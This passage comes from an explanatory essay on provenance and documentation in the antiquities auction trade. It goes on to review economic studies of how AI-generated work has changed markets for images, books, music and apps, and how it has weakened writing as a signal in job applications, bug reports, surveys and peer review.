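*Through a glass, darkly* offers an explanation that gives the rules less credit. Sotheby's cut the number of lots in every department, and its total fell from 160,000 in 2002 to 85,000 in 2007, while the average price rose from $35,000 to $50,000. Rules about antiquities can't explain a decline in departments that don't sell them. Selling fewer, more expensive items saves money on catalogues and handling, and a New York dealer reported in 2004 that the firm had set a minimum of $5,000 per lot.

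Cylinder seals are small engraved stones from ancient Iraq and its neighbours. Sotheby's in New York all but stopped selling them after 2003, the year the United Nations reaffirmed its ban on trade in looted Iraqi antiquities. A 2006 analysis concluded that the ban was the likely cause. But seals that had demonstrably left Iraq decades earlier disappeared from the sales too, although the ban gave no reason to refuse them. Seals were also cheap. Only three of the 96 lots in a well-documented collection that Sotheby's sold in 1998 brought more than $5,000. At Christie's in London, sales of seals also fell after 2003 but began to recover in 2009, and most of the seals sold in the recovery had documents showing that they had left Iraq before 1990.

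The same objection applies to Cambodian sculpture. Through the 1990s, Sotheby's in New York offered between 10 and 28 Cambodian pieces a year without provenance. After the United States restricted imports from Cambodia in 1999, the number was four or fewer in every year but one. The restrictions may not explain the drop, because the firm's Indian and Southeast Asian sales as a whole also shrank, even though the United States had no agreement restricting imports from India or Thailand. Gordon Lobay found no effect on sales of central Italian antiquities after the American agreement with Italy in 2001.

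Sellers also adjusted their descriptions. Gilgan found that until 1991, Sotheby's regularly described Maya objects as coming from the Petén, a region mostly in Guatemala. When the United States restricted imports from the Petén that year, Sotheby's switched almost entirely to "Lowlands", a vaguer term for a larger area that includes the Petén.

Devlin suggests that auction houses also moved sales to whichever city had the looser rules. Between 2000 and 2019, Sotheby's, Christie's and Bonhams sold 129 lots of Cycladic figurines. Sales peaked at 13 in 2003, mostly in New York, just after Britain joined the UNESCO treaty. From 2011 to 2013, after Greece and the United States agreed on import restrictions, New York sales fell from four a year to three while London sales rose from six to eight.

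The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. One collector's death can put several figurines on the market, and a rise from six to eight could easily be chance. Eleven of the 13 figurines in the 2003 peak had a traceable or pre-1970 history, so their owners had little to gain by avoiding London. Sotheby's also had a different reason to prefer New York, where it had moved its antiquities sales after the journalist Peter Watson exposed its part in the trade in illegally exported objects. When an EU directive on returning cultural objects came into force in 2014, London sales fell from eight to one, but New York sales didn't rise.

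Devlin's evidence that lots moved between firms is stronger. As Sotheby's gave up cheaper figurines, Christie's and Bonhams took on more of the heads, fragments and plainer types. Anyone who looked only at Sotheby's would have thought the market was cleaning itself up. Of the 129 lots at the three houses, 60 had a history that began after 1970 or was too sparse to check, and sold for about $3.5 million in New York and £2.1 million in London.

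Auction records don't show what happens to an object after all three houses turn it away. Its owner may sell it through a dealer or an online listing, with no public catalogue and often no published price. If rules pushed undocumented objects into those channels, the auction data would show the same improvement as if the objects had left the market.

### Orphans and invented collectors

The trade calls a lawful antiquity without papers an "orphan". Papers can be missing for innocent reasons. Until fairly recently nobody expected a collector to keep the receipt for a small Roman lamp, and heirs threw away the receipts that existed. Dealers argue that a missing document doesn't prove a crime, and that whoever claims an object should have to prove that somebody stole it.

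In 2018 Sotheby's planned to auction a small bronze horse that one couple and their heirs had owned for 45 years. Greece objected, and Sotheby's withdrew the horse the day before the sale. According to The Art Newspaper, the firm and the heirs then sued Greece, saying there was no evidence of smuggling. They lost because American courts had no jurisdiction over Greece in the matter, so the judges never decided who owned the horse. The practical result for the heirs was much the same as losing on the merits, since few buyers will pay full price for an object that a government has publicly claimed.

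Dealers also complain about cost. Herman (2026), in *Is art market regulation too much of a 'good thing'?*, argues that large auction houses can employ compliance teams while small dealers can't, and that the rules often punish paperwork errors. His example is Britain's money-laundering rules, under which the authorities fined more than 200 art businesses between 2022 and September 2025, none of them for laundering money. Import licences for antiquities could similarly burden small firms, because documenting the history of a $500 lamp costs about as much as documenting that of a $500,000 statue.

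Archaeologists answer that most undocumented objects were looted or forged. Around 90% of known Cycladic figurines have no recorded find spot, and David Gill and Christopher Chippindale estimated in 1993 that looters may have opened as many as 12,000 graves to obtain them. The mix of figurines on the market also differs from the mix found in excavations. Devlin counts 216 intact figurines from excavated settlements and cemeteries, of which 147 are plain, schematic figures and only 43 are the human figures with folded arms that collectors prefer. Of the 77 intact figurines at auction, 62 had folded arms. Looters who kept the valuable types and threw away the rest would produce this pattern, and so would forgers who copied the valuable types. No scientific test can date a marble figurine after it has been removed from the ground.

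Buying orphaned antiquities to rescue them can lead to more looting. In 1986 a museum opened in Athens with the stated aim of buying orphaned Cycladic figurines to keep them in Greece. Dealers learned that the museum paid well, and Devlin says its purchases sped up the looting. Any rule that lets honest owners sell without papers also lets looters do so, and buyers usually can't tell the two apart.

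A rule that rewards documentation also gives people a reason to forge it. If documents add 72%, a $10,000 vase is worth $17,200 with a convincing letter. Robert Hecht, the dealer who sold the Metropolitan Museum a Greek vase by the painter Euphronios in 1972, supplied two such letters. *The Antiquities Trade* (Brodie, 2014) describes how he used them to present the vase as the property of a Lebanese collector, Dikran Sarrafian. Italy maintained that looters had taken it from a tomb near Rome, and the museum eventually gave it back. Schultz and a partner went further and invented an English collector, Thomas Alcock. They made labels for his supposed collection and aged them with tea.

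Medici obtained genuine papers for looted objects by consigning them to Sotheby's through one company and buying them back through another. Each piece then had a real auction record that he could show to the next buyer. A public exhibition can also give an object a record that helps it sell. In 1990 Greece tried to stop Sotheby's in London from selling figurines that had appeared in a German show in 1976, and failed because it hadn't protested when they were exhibited.

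Many histories are too vague to check. "From an old European collection" commits the seller to nothing specific, and a family story about a grandfather is hard to disprove. The problem hasn't gone away. *Missing in Action* (2026) examined three bronze helmets and two masks in a Christie's sale in London in December 2025 and reported significant warning signs in how the house advertised them and in their declared histories. The paper covers only these five of the 68 lots, chosen because of an interest in armour, so it can't show how common such problems are.

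### The date, the courts and the next buyer

The 1970 cutoff had little effect by itself. For about three decades afterward, most antiquities at auction had no recorded provenance, and the big houses sold them openly. The UNESCO treaty gave private collectors in New York or London no direct reason to ask for papers. The cutoff did change museum buying once museums adopted it as a rule. It also gave sellers a reason to claim that an object's history began before 1970, and forgers can put any year on the papers. A history that starts in 1968 is worth much more than one that starts in 1972.

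Criminal liability is the most likely cause of the change in the auction trade. Buyers and sellers started to treat documents differently after 2003, by which time courts had shown that a dealer could go to prison, and Beltrametti and Marrone link the change to punitive rulings. But the Iraq war also put looted antiquities in the newspapers that year, and Sotheby's was already moving to more expensive lots, which probably explains much of the drop in the number of lots. The rising premium for documents is harder to explain without the courts, because an auction house can choose to sell fewer, more expensive objects but cannot make bidders value paperwork more.

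A few prosecutions affected thousands of objects that no prosecutor had looked at, because buyers worried about resale. That worry probably accounts for much of the premium for documented objects, although no study has separated it from buyers' fear of being prosecuted or from dislike of looting. It also explains why undocumented objects sell for less, since a collector who worries about the next buyer will discount an undocumented vase even when convinced that it is lawful.

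None of this is good evidence that looters dug less. Auction records begin when an object reaches a saleroom, and a looted object may sit in a warehouse for decades before that. Looting in the Cyclades has largely stabilised, but Devlin attributes this to tourism, more archaeological work on the islands, and residents who value their heritage more.

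## What has AI-made work done to markets for images, books and music?

People rarely resell stock photographs, e-books or songs, so only the first buyer's judgement matters in those markets. A collector, by contrast, pays less for an undocumented vase partly because the next buyer may refuse it. If human sellers leave, the cause may be adverse selection, where buyers who cannot tell human from machine work pay less for both, or substitution, where buyers choose the machine work instead. The best evidence for distinguishing the two comes from a stock-image site that labelled its AI pictures.

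### Labelled AI pictures at a fixed price

The site that Goldberg and Lam studied licenses almost half a billion images and videos to businesses, bloggers and journalists. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and every image costs the same. The artist gets a third of the price, or about $1 a month for each image used under a $30 plan that covers ten.

In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. Sellers had to label every image they made wholly or partly with AI. Staff and software screened uploads, and sellers who lied lost their accounts and all the images in them. Buyers could see the labels and filter by them.

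Because of copyright worries, the site barred AI images from the part of its catalogue that shows real brands or illustrates the news. A search for "Starbucks" still returned human work, while a search for "tennis ball" could return both human and AI images. Goldberg and Lam used 395 branded search terms as the control group for 1,445 ordinary ones in a difference-in-differences comparison. Their data covered about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists.

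From the seventh month after the announcement, the ordinary search terms had changed as follows, relative to the branded ones:

| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active sellers per month | up 88% | down 23% |
| New images per month | up 119% | down 20% |
| Sales | up 48% | down 32% |
| Share of new images that sold | down 4.8 percentage points | down 5.6 percentage points |

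Goldberg and Lam report a figure of 39% for total sales, but that is the raw coefficient from a regression on logarithms, which converts to about 48%. They could see whether an image had sold, but not how often.

Buyers knew the images were AI-made when they chose them, so human sellers lost out to a substitute. Akerlof's mechanism could hardly have operated here, because the site fixed the price, so a large number of poor images couldn't lower it.

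The departures also don't seem to fit a lemons market, where the best sellers leave first. Goldberg and Lam trained software on earlier sales to predict which images buyers would want, and it rated new human images slightly higher than earlier ones. They infer that the weaker artists had left. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," Goldberg said in Waikar's *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (2025). Human output had also dropped by about 14% in the six months after the announcement, when the site had few AI images to confuse buyers.

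The branded images used as a control group sold far better than ordinary ones even before the change, when about 82% of new branded images sold, compared with 24% of ordinary ones. If artists responded to the change by photographing more branded subjects, such as coffee chains, and fewer ordinary ones, such as tennis balls, the comparison exaggerates the decline in human-made images, although Goldberg and Lam got largely similar results with other control groups. Because the price was fixed, the data also can't show whether buyers would have paid extra for a human picture.

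Human output fell by about 17% in categories with pictures of people, compared with 23% in the others. The site requires a signed release from anyone who appears in an image. A photographer can easily get one from a model, but it is harder for someone whose AI picture happens to resemble a stranger. Goldberg and Lam suggest that the release gave human artists a way to set their work apart. The difference is only marginally significant, but it is the closest the study comes to a test of provenance. Human sellers did worse in small niche categories, and AI took over almost all production in some of them.

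### 3D models that few people bought

AI work has sold much less well on CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models used in games, videos and architects' designs. According to CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026*, AI models made up 17.6% of uploads between June 2025 and May 2026, but only 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue. Those shares imply that the average AI model sold for about 42% of the price of the average human one.

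CGTrader is describing its own sales, and it has a reason to reassure the human designers who bring in nearly all its revenue. Comparing uploads with purchases also makes AI models look less popular than they are, because customers buy from the whole catalogue, which Rogelberg (2026), in *Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets*, puts at more than two million models. CGTrader had accepted AI models for only about a year, and in that time their share of purchases more than tripled, from about 1% to 3.5%.

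Even so, the contrast with the stock-image site is large. Quality and use explain it better than price does, because AI-made 3D models were cheap on CGTrader and sold badly, while AI pictures cost the same as human ones and sold well. A stock picture only has to look right next to an article, whereas a 3D model has to work inside someone else's project. A model for 3D printing must be watertight and correctly scaled, or the print fails. In CGTrader's customer survey, 20% of buyers had tried AI models and found them inadequate, and 5% said they worked well.

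CGTrader's published summary doesn't say whether listings carry an AI label. But buyers can inspect previews, wireframes and specifications before they pay, so they can often spot a bad 3D model without knowing whether AI made it.

Human designers may still be worse off. Over the year, listings grew by 18.5% and units sold by 5.1%, while the average price fell by 9.7%. If those figures describe the whole catalogue, the average listing earned about 20% less than a year earlier. That would fit the complaints about CGTrader and its rival TurboSquid in CGPress' *Artists report sales of 3D models are falling* (2026). But only about one upload in six was AI-made, so much of the added competition came from human designers. Prices fell most steeply for the lowest-rated models, and top-rated work kept about two-thirds of revenue.

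### E-books with no label

Amazon requires authors to tell the company when an e-book contains AI-generated content, but it doesn't pass this information on to readers. A lemons problem is therefore more likely on Amazon than on a site that labels AI-generated work.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that new e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Amazon says its internal figures show less growth but won't share them, according to FlowingData's *generated book slop* (2026). Reimers and Waldfogel also ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 titles. The share containing AI text was close to zero until 2022 and passed 60% during 2025.

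Most of these books found few readers. Among books of the same category and age, those with AI text had about 61% fewer ratings. They also had lower average star ratings (4.22 against 4.46) and were cheaper ($7.93 against $16.53). Part of the gap exists because inexperienced and less popular authors were more likely to use AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained.

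Authors who were publishing before chatbots arrived released more books after 2023. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, a later version of the paper, also reports that their output of books without AI text held steady. Readers gained a little from the extra choice. The earlier version estimated the gain at about 7% of the value readers got from new e-books in 2025, and the later one describes it as modest.

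*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* has less comforting findings for human authors. It follows 14,419 self-published novels, none of which disclose whether AI wrote any of the text. Novels in which AI wrote more than a quarter of the text made up 20% of the titles and earned 11.3% of the revenue, but their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. The best-selling of these novels earned $643,000 in a year.

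The paper also compares what novels earned from pre-orders and their first 90 days on sale. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per novel with no AI text fell in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, the last genre AI text reached, where these novels earned 35% more. A general slump in e-books would probably have reduced revenue in that genre too.

Revenue per book rose in 2024 before it fell, so the result depends on which years one compares. Machine-written novels that Pangram missed would count as human and could pull down the human average, but this probably matters little because the study counted a novel as human only if Pangram flagged none of its passages. The paper's most dramatic comparison, in which the number of novels selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew 9-fold, is less useful because the sample contains only novels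 released since January 2023. It started nearly empty and then filled up with older titles, which usually sell less each month.

Human authors can keep writing even when they earn less per book. Many novelists have no better-paid work to do in the evenings, and a book that takes a year to write may come out long after its author has noticed the drop in income.

### Songs that bots listen to

AI music makes up a much larger share of Deezer's uploads than of its streams. Fully AI-generated tracks were 18% of daily uploads in April 2025, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reports that by June 2026 they were more than half of uploads on the busiest days, or about 90,000 tracks a day. They account for 1–3% of streams.

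Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* gives Deezer's estimate that up to 85% of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. Fraudsters use bots to play their own tracks and collect the royalties. If AI tracks had 2% of all streams, real plays of them made up about 0.3% of all streams. On the same figures, AI tracks would account for about a fifth of fake plays, so most streaming fraud would involve other music.

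The fraud hurts musicians because of how services divide royalties. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several others pay pro rata, so an artist's share of the royalties equals the artist's share of the streams. If the pool is $1 million and a singer has 1 million of 100 million plays, the singer earns $10,000. If bots then add 5 million plays to other tracks, the singer gets about $9,520, even though fans are listening as much as before. Accurate labels on every track would not prevent this. Deezer excludes the fake plays it detects from its royalty calculations, and in July 2026 it said it would delete AI tracks that people use for fraud or that nobody has played for six months.

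Low listening figures for AI music only partly reflect what listeners think of it, because any song left out of recommendations gets few plays. According to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Deezer has tagged AI tracks since 2025 and keeps them out of its recommendations, and it had done this to more than 42 million tracks by October 2026.

Tags don't guarantee that listeners notice AI music, either. In a survey that Deezer published in November 2026, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's data indicated that 57% did. If the survey respondents resemble the users in Deezer's data, at least 31% of users have such music in their playlists without knowing it.

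### Apps after the coding agents

Something similar has happened with software. Rogelberg describes research by Dennis Zhang, a marketing professor at Washington University in St. Louis, on smartphone apps released since the coding agents Claude Code and Codex appeared. Zhang estimated that by April 2026 the agents had raised the number of new apps by about 160% compared with two years earlier, but the number with more than ten reviews fell significantly.

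Zhang says this result isn't causal, and new apps have had less time to collect reviews. His explanations are that newcomers who rely on AI build clumsier apps, and that some users avoid apps that look wholly machine-made. The drop could also come from crowding, with the same users spreading their attention over many more apps.

### Artists who held back their work

People can also withdraw their work from a market because they object to what happens there. In November 2022 the art site DeviantArt launched an image generator called DreamUp and by default allowed the use of members' pictures to train it. The site reversed the default two days later, after an outcry.

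Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, compared 4,388 digital artists on one site, whose style an image generator can imitate, with 559 makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts, whose work it threatens much less. Nobody in either group used AI. Through 2023 the digital artists posted about 21% fewer works than they would have if they had followed the craft artists' trend. A different method gave a fall of 12%, which was not statistically significant.

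About 1,470 of these artists also posted on Instagram, where the digital artists' output didn't detectably change. They seem to have kept making art but stopped showing some of it on DeviantArt. As far as Lin could judge from likes and comments, they weren't holding back only their best pieces.

Lin attributes the withdrawal to fear that AI would learn from the pictures. The Instagram comparison can't fully establish this, because artists might also have found DeviantArt less rewarding once AI pictures crowded it. A study by Christian Peukert and colleagues, which Lin cites, makes Lin's explanation more plausible. When a stock-photo site released 25,000 images for AI research, photographers whose work was included cut their new uploads by 40%. The release put no rival pictures on sale, so they were reacting to the use of their work.

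### Where a lemons problem could be hiding

The markets differ in what buyers could see, and none of them has clearly unravelled:

| Market | Could buyers see the origin? | Price | Volume | Human supply | Likeliest mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock images | Yes, by label | Fixed | New images more than doubled | Down about a fifth | Substitution |
| 3D models | Unclear, but they could check quality | Average down 9.7% | Listings up 18.5% | No count; some artists report lower sales | Congestion |
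| Self-published e-books | No | AI books cheaper | Monthly releases tripled | Stable, but earning less per novel | Congestion and substitution |
| Music on Deezer | Yes, by tag, though many didn't notice | Flat subscription | AI over half of uploads on peak days | No count | Royalty fraud |
| Phone apps | Unclear | No data | New apps up about 160% | No count | Congestion |
| Art on DeviantArt | Mostly, by tag | No data | AI users posted more | Digital artists posted up to 21% less | Objection to AI training |

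E-books are the only market in the table where sellers clearly knew the origin and buyers didn't. Reimers and Waldfogel found that both the number and the quality of human-written books stayed stable through 2025, whereas the better human writers should have been the first to give up if readers had come to distrust every unfamiliar author. Readers can sample a novel before they buy it and see what others thought of it, which probably protects good authors even when nobody knows who used a chatbot. This protection is weaker for travel guides and health books, where readers can't easily check the facts. Reimers and Waldfogel found some of the fastest growth in travel, where monthly releases rose about ninefold.

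### When hidden AI use comes to light

After forgery scandals in the art trade, prices fell for undocumented works by the same artists, including genuine ones. Researchers could test for hidden distrust among book buyers in a similar way, by checking whether sales of other unlabelled novels fall after readers learn that a machine wrote one of them.

In 2026, the publisher Hachette cancelled *Shy Girl*, a horror novel, after an independent analysis found that AI had written most of it. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* mentions the case but doesn't measure its effect on other horror novels, and its comparison of launch revenue ends with books released in 2025. The cancellation shows that an author can lose a contract when AI use is exposed. It is weak evidence of how readers would have reacted, since a publisher has its own reasons to drop a book, including doubts about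 whether it can hold the copyright.

Self-published authors don't risk being dropped by a publisher. The same paper cites an author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies. That is about 250 copies per title, so no single book matters much. If readers turn against one pen name, the author can keep selling under the other 20.

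The evidence used to expose AI-made work can also be wrong. The Week's *When bots write books* describes Antonio Bricio, an engineering consultant whose science-fiction manuscript many publishers had rejected. He ran it through the detector Originality.ai, which reported with 100% confidence that he had used AI. After he deleted a few sentences, it rated the manuscript 100% human.

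## What happens when writing no longer shows skill or effort?

A reader who buys a novel can judge the novel itself, but an employer with sixty applications for a small coding job reads them only to guess who will do the job well. Editors read pitches for the same reason. People who commission surveys, reviews or expert reports also tend to treat careful writing as evidence of careful work.

Michael Spence argued in 1973 that an action can reveal ability even if it is useless in itself. For example, suppose a magazine commissions gardening articles. An article by an able writer is worth $500 to the magazine and one by a weaker writer $300, and half the writers are able. Editors can't tell them apart, but some writers send a pitch tailored to the magazine. Preparing one takes an able writer $80 worth of time and a weaker writer $250 worth, because the weaker writer has to look everything up.

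If editors pay $500 to writers who send a tailored pitch and $300 to the rest, a pitch raises a writer's pay by $200. After the cost of writing it, an able writer gains $120 and a weaker writer would lose $50, so only able writers send one. The pitch is a costly signal, an action that shows ability because it costs able people less than it costs others. It works as long as it costs able writers less than $200 and weaker writers more than $200.

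If a chatbot cuts the cost of a tailored pitch to $1 for everyone, every writer sends one. Editors know this and pay everyone the average of $400. After costs, able writers end up with $399, down from $420, and weaker writers also end up with $399, up from $300. Every pitch may be accurate and sincere, but editors learn nothing from it because everyone sends one. The signal fails as soon as a pitch costs a weaker writer less than $200.

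If the magazine hires everyone, the writers as a group are better off, because they no longer spend time on pitches. If it has only one vacancy, the change does harm, because the magazine used to pick an able writer every time and now picks a weaker one half the time. The average article is therefore worth $100 less.

### Coding jobs on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a short proposal and a price. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications for them.

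They had an AI model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well each one engaged with the particular job. A proposal that a freelancer had copied almost word for word from an earlier one got no credit for tailoring. They measured effort as the time between a freelancer opening the job advertisement and applying. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the average was about a minute and a half, so a freelancer could stand out with fairly little effort.

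| Coding jobs on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that matches a one-standard-deviation better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Price cut that matches a one-standard-deviation better reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point of proposal score | 1.7 percentage points | none |

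Before ChatGPT, a clearly better proposal improved a freelancer's chances as much as bidding about $26 less (the first price cut in the table). Employers had good reason to pay more for better proposals, because freelancers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

Afterwards, proposals that freelancers generated with the website's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, and those they spent more time on tended to score lower. Tailoring no longer predicted five-star work. Scores varied more than before, and employers could still see which proposals were better tailored, but they could no longer learn much about the freelancer from the difference.

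Chatbots may not have caused all of these changes, because the jobs and the people applying may also have changed. The timing does fit, since the effect of a good proposal on hiring began to fall soon after ChatGPT's release and fell further after the website introduced its AI tool in April 2023. The five-star result covers only freelancers who won jobs, 1,659 of them in the later period, and employers may have chosen those with weak proposals for other good qualities.

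### What the simulation adds

Galdin and Silbert isolated the effect of losing the signal by modeling the market before ChatGPT and then removing the proposals, with everything else unchanged. Employers in the simulation see only each freelancer's price, reputation, country and time of arrival.

In the simulated market, employers hire freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fall by 5%. Freelancers' gains from the market fall by about 4%, while employers' gains rise by less than 1% because lower wages make up for weaker hires. Combined gains fall by 1%.

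Able freelancers lose out in the model mostly because they tend to charge more. Without proposals as a signal of ability, price counts for more, and an able freelancer with better-paid work elsewhere can't match the lowest bids. Reputation and country do little to help employers identify able freelancers, since they explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Losing the signal would have done much less damage if able freelancers had been the cheapest.

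The 19% figure probably overstates what had happened by 2024, because the simulation treats proposals as worthless, while real employers still gave them some weight. The model also estimates "ability" from bids and from the time freelancers spent on proposals, so its measure may include enthusiasm as well as skill. But the model may understate the damage in one respect, because it assumes that the same people keep applying and so can't show adverse selection.

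### Two more tests of the cover letter

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website's AI tool more closely in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. Only members on the more expensive plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it. That let the researchers compare members with and without access, using 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs over eight months.

The tool made its users' letters much better tailored and raised their chance of a private message from the employer by about 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 7%. That estimate is only marginally significant, and the gain faded after two months. The weakest writers' letters improved most, which narrowed the gap between strong and weak letters that employers had been relying on.

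Across the market, the link between a tailored letter and a message from the employer fell by 51%, and the link with a job offer fell by 79%, even though freelancers used the tool for only 17% of letters. An employer who can't tell which letters come from the tool has to give less weight to all of them, including those people wrote themselves.

Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled. This is consistent with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, in which the number of hires barely changes and the main difference is who gets hired. But both studies use data from the same website, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had studied separate markets.

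A study of cover letters for permanent jobs found a milder result. In *Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in February 2026), 137 Dutch university students wrote letters to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. About half could use a version of ChatGPT that is now very old. Two recruiters from each company rated the letters without knowing about the experiment.

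In an experiment with 137 students, ChatGPT improved job application letters by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly in their openings and closings, and helped the weakest writers most. It had no detectable effect on the chance of an interview, but the experiment was small and could have missed a modest effect. Recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's reasons for wanting the job, and ChatGPT did not measurably improve either. It removed more than a third of the language errors but used longer words that made the letters harder to read.

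In a second experiment, 401 other recruiters rated some of the same letters. Those who had to guess which letters ChatGPT had helped with were right 49% of the time. Those who knew for certain gave higher marks than the guessers to the best letters that students had written alone, and didn't mark down the others. That suggests employers would still value the signal if they could trust it, but the top group contained only two letters written without ChatGPT. Using a model based on these experiments, Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate that AI-assisted letters could reduce the labour market's efficiency by up to 0.8%, close to the 1% from Freelancer.com.

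### Reports of security flaws

The same thing happened to people who buy expertise rather than labour. curl is a free program for moving data over the internet, with many billions of installations. In 2019 the project began paying people who found security flaws in it, and by mid-2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 real flaws, or about $1,100 each. Writing a convincing report used to take hours of studying the code, so maintainers had reason to take detailed reports seriously.

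Chatbots then made it easy to describe flaws that didn't exist. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from a talk by curl's lead developer, includes a report about a function that isn't in the program, with an invented record of the crash. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that about 20% of that year's submissions were such "AI slop" and about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. At two reports a week, 5% is about one real flaw every ten weeks.

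According to LWN, a news site for free software, Stenberg first tried to recover the lost information by requiring everyone who submitted a report to say on a form whether AI had helped. The first few answered honestly, but the admissions soon stopped. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also shamed them in public, which helped only a little. On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying for reports.

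After spring 2026 the invented reports almost disappeared, even though all of the hundreds of reports that had arrived in recent months involved AI (Stenberg, 2026, *ignore the slop*). Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were gambling on a payout. But AI models also improved a great deal in the same months, and one project's experience isn't enough to separate the two causes.

The reports had become mostly accurate, and there were far more of them. They came in at more than one a day by May, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026), and at about ten a day for a time in October. Each report still took hours or days to assess, according to Stenberg's slides. The slides also quote Contrast Security, which described an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having an engineer spend half an hour on each finding came to $128,000. The company sells security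 products and may have exaggerated, but review cost about 400 times as much as the scan, so it would still cost far more even if the estimate were much too high.

In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl's maintainers 45 claimed vulnerabilities to sort through. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three weren't bugs. The last had the facts backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. So 41 of the 45 claims identified real bugs, but the reports were a poor guide to what was urgent.

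Knowing that AI helped write a fault report is now useless to curl's maintainers, because AI helps write all of them. A reproducer, a small test that triggers the fault, is more useful. Reproducers used to be hard to make and now take a prompt or two. A signal in Spence's sense loses its value when it becomes easy to produce, but a reproducer remains informative because one for an imaginary fault fails when someone runs it. It still doesn't show whether a fault is dangerous or merely annoying, and the maintainers spend most of their time working that out.

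### Surveys, peer reviews and footnotes

Online survey panels pay people small sums to answer questions, and researchers include attention checks to catch anyone who isn't reading. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 checks. It cost about five cents to run per survey, while a person might earn $1.50 for completing one. His experiment shows what a cheat could do, but doesn't measure how many people already cheat this way. Surveys are a particularly bad case because the buyer wants to know what people think. A machine's answer is worthless for that purpose, however fluent, whereas an accurate bug report from a machine can still be useful to curl. The pollster may also never find out where an answer came from.

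A long, specific peer review used to be good evidence that an expert had read the paper. The company behind the detector Pangram screened about 76,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and labelled 21% of them fully AI-generated. Some of those reviews may have been good, but the organisers wanted an expert's judgement, and a detailed review no longer shows that they got it.

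In consultancy, footnotes used to be evidence that someone had looked up the source. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of the fee for a government report on welfare rules, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, had noticed references to nonexistent publications and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, the firm disclosed that it had used an AI model. These errors were fairly easy to catch because anyone can look up a reference. The government would have found it much harder to tell whether the consultants had thought carefully about the advice, which is most of what it was paying for.

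### What buyers use instead

On Freelancer.com, employers relied more on freelancers' track records, which a chatbot can't produce on demand. Cui and colleagues found that a freelancer's position in the site's review-based ranking counted about 5% more towards getting a message from the employer, but no more towards getting a job offer. Galdin and Silbert found a larger shift, in which the value of a better reputation rose from about $28 to $46.

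That shift is hard on newcomers, who used to be able to make up for a short history with a thoughtful proposal and now have to work for much less. Before ChatGPT, if a freelancer's reputation score was one standard deviation below a rival's, a proposal one standard deviation better than the rival's made up for almost all of the difference, leaving a gap of about $2 in price. Afterwards, the same advantage left a gap of about $31, in a market where the average winning bid was $108.

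One sign in Galdin and Silbert's data points the other way. Among the applications that employers seem to have looked at, the share from freelancers not yet hired on the website rose from 8% before ChatGPT to 15% afterwards, mainly because many more newcomers were applying. Neither study reports how many newcomers won jobs. Cui and colleagues worry about harm to newcomers but don't measure it, so the $31 gap is the best evidence available, though it comes from comparing two periods that also differed in other ways.

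References are another replacement for writing as a signal of skill or effort. The Wharton economist Judd Kessler argues in Knowledge at Wharton that a reference keeps its value even if AI writes it, because the referee's reputation is at stake. He and Sara Heller gave randomly chosen young people a short letter of recommendation from the supervisor of their summer job. The letter raised their employment by 4.5% over the next year and their earnings by 4.9% over four years. They had very little work history, so references can help newcomers who have had at least one job. The experiment doesn't show whether they got jobs that would otherwise have gone to young people without a letter.

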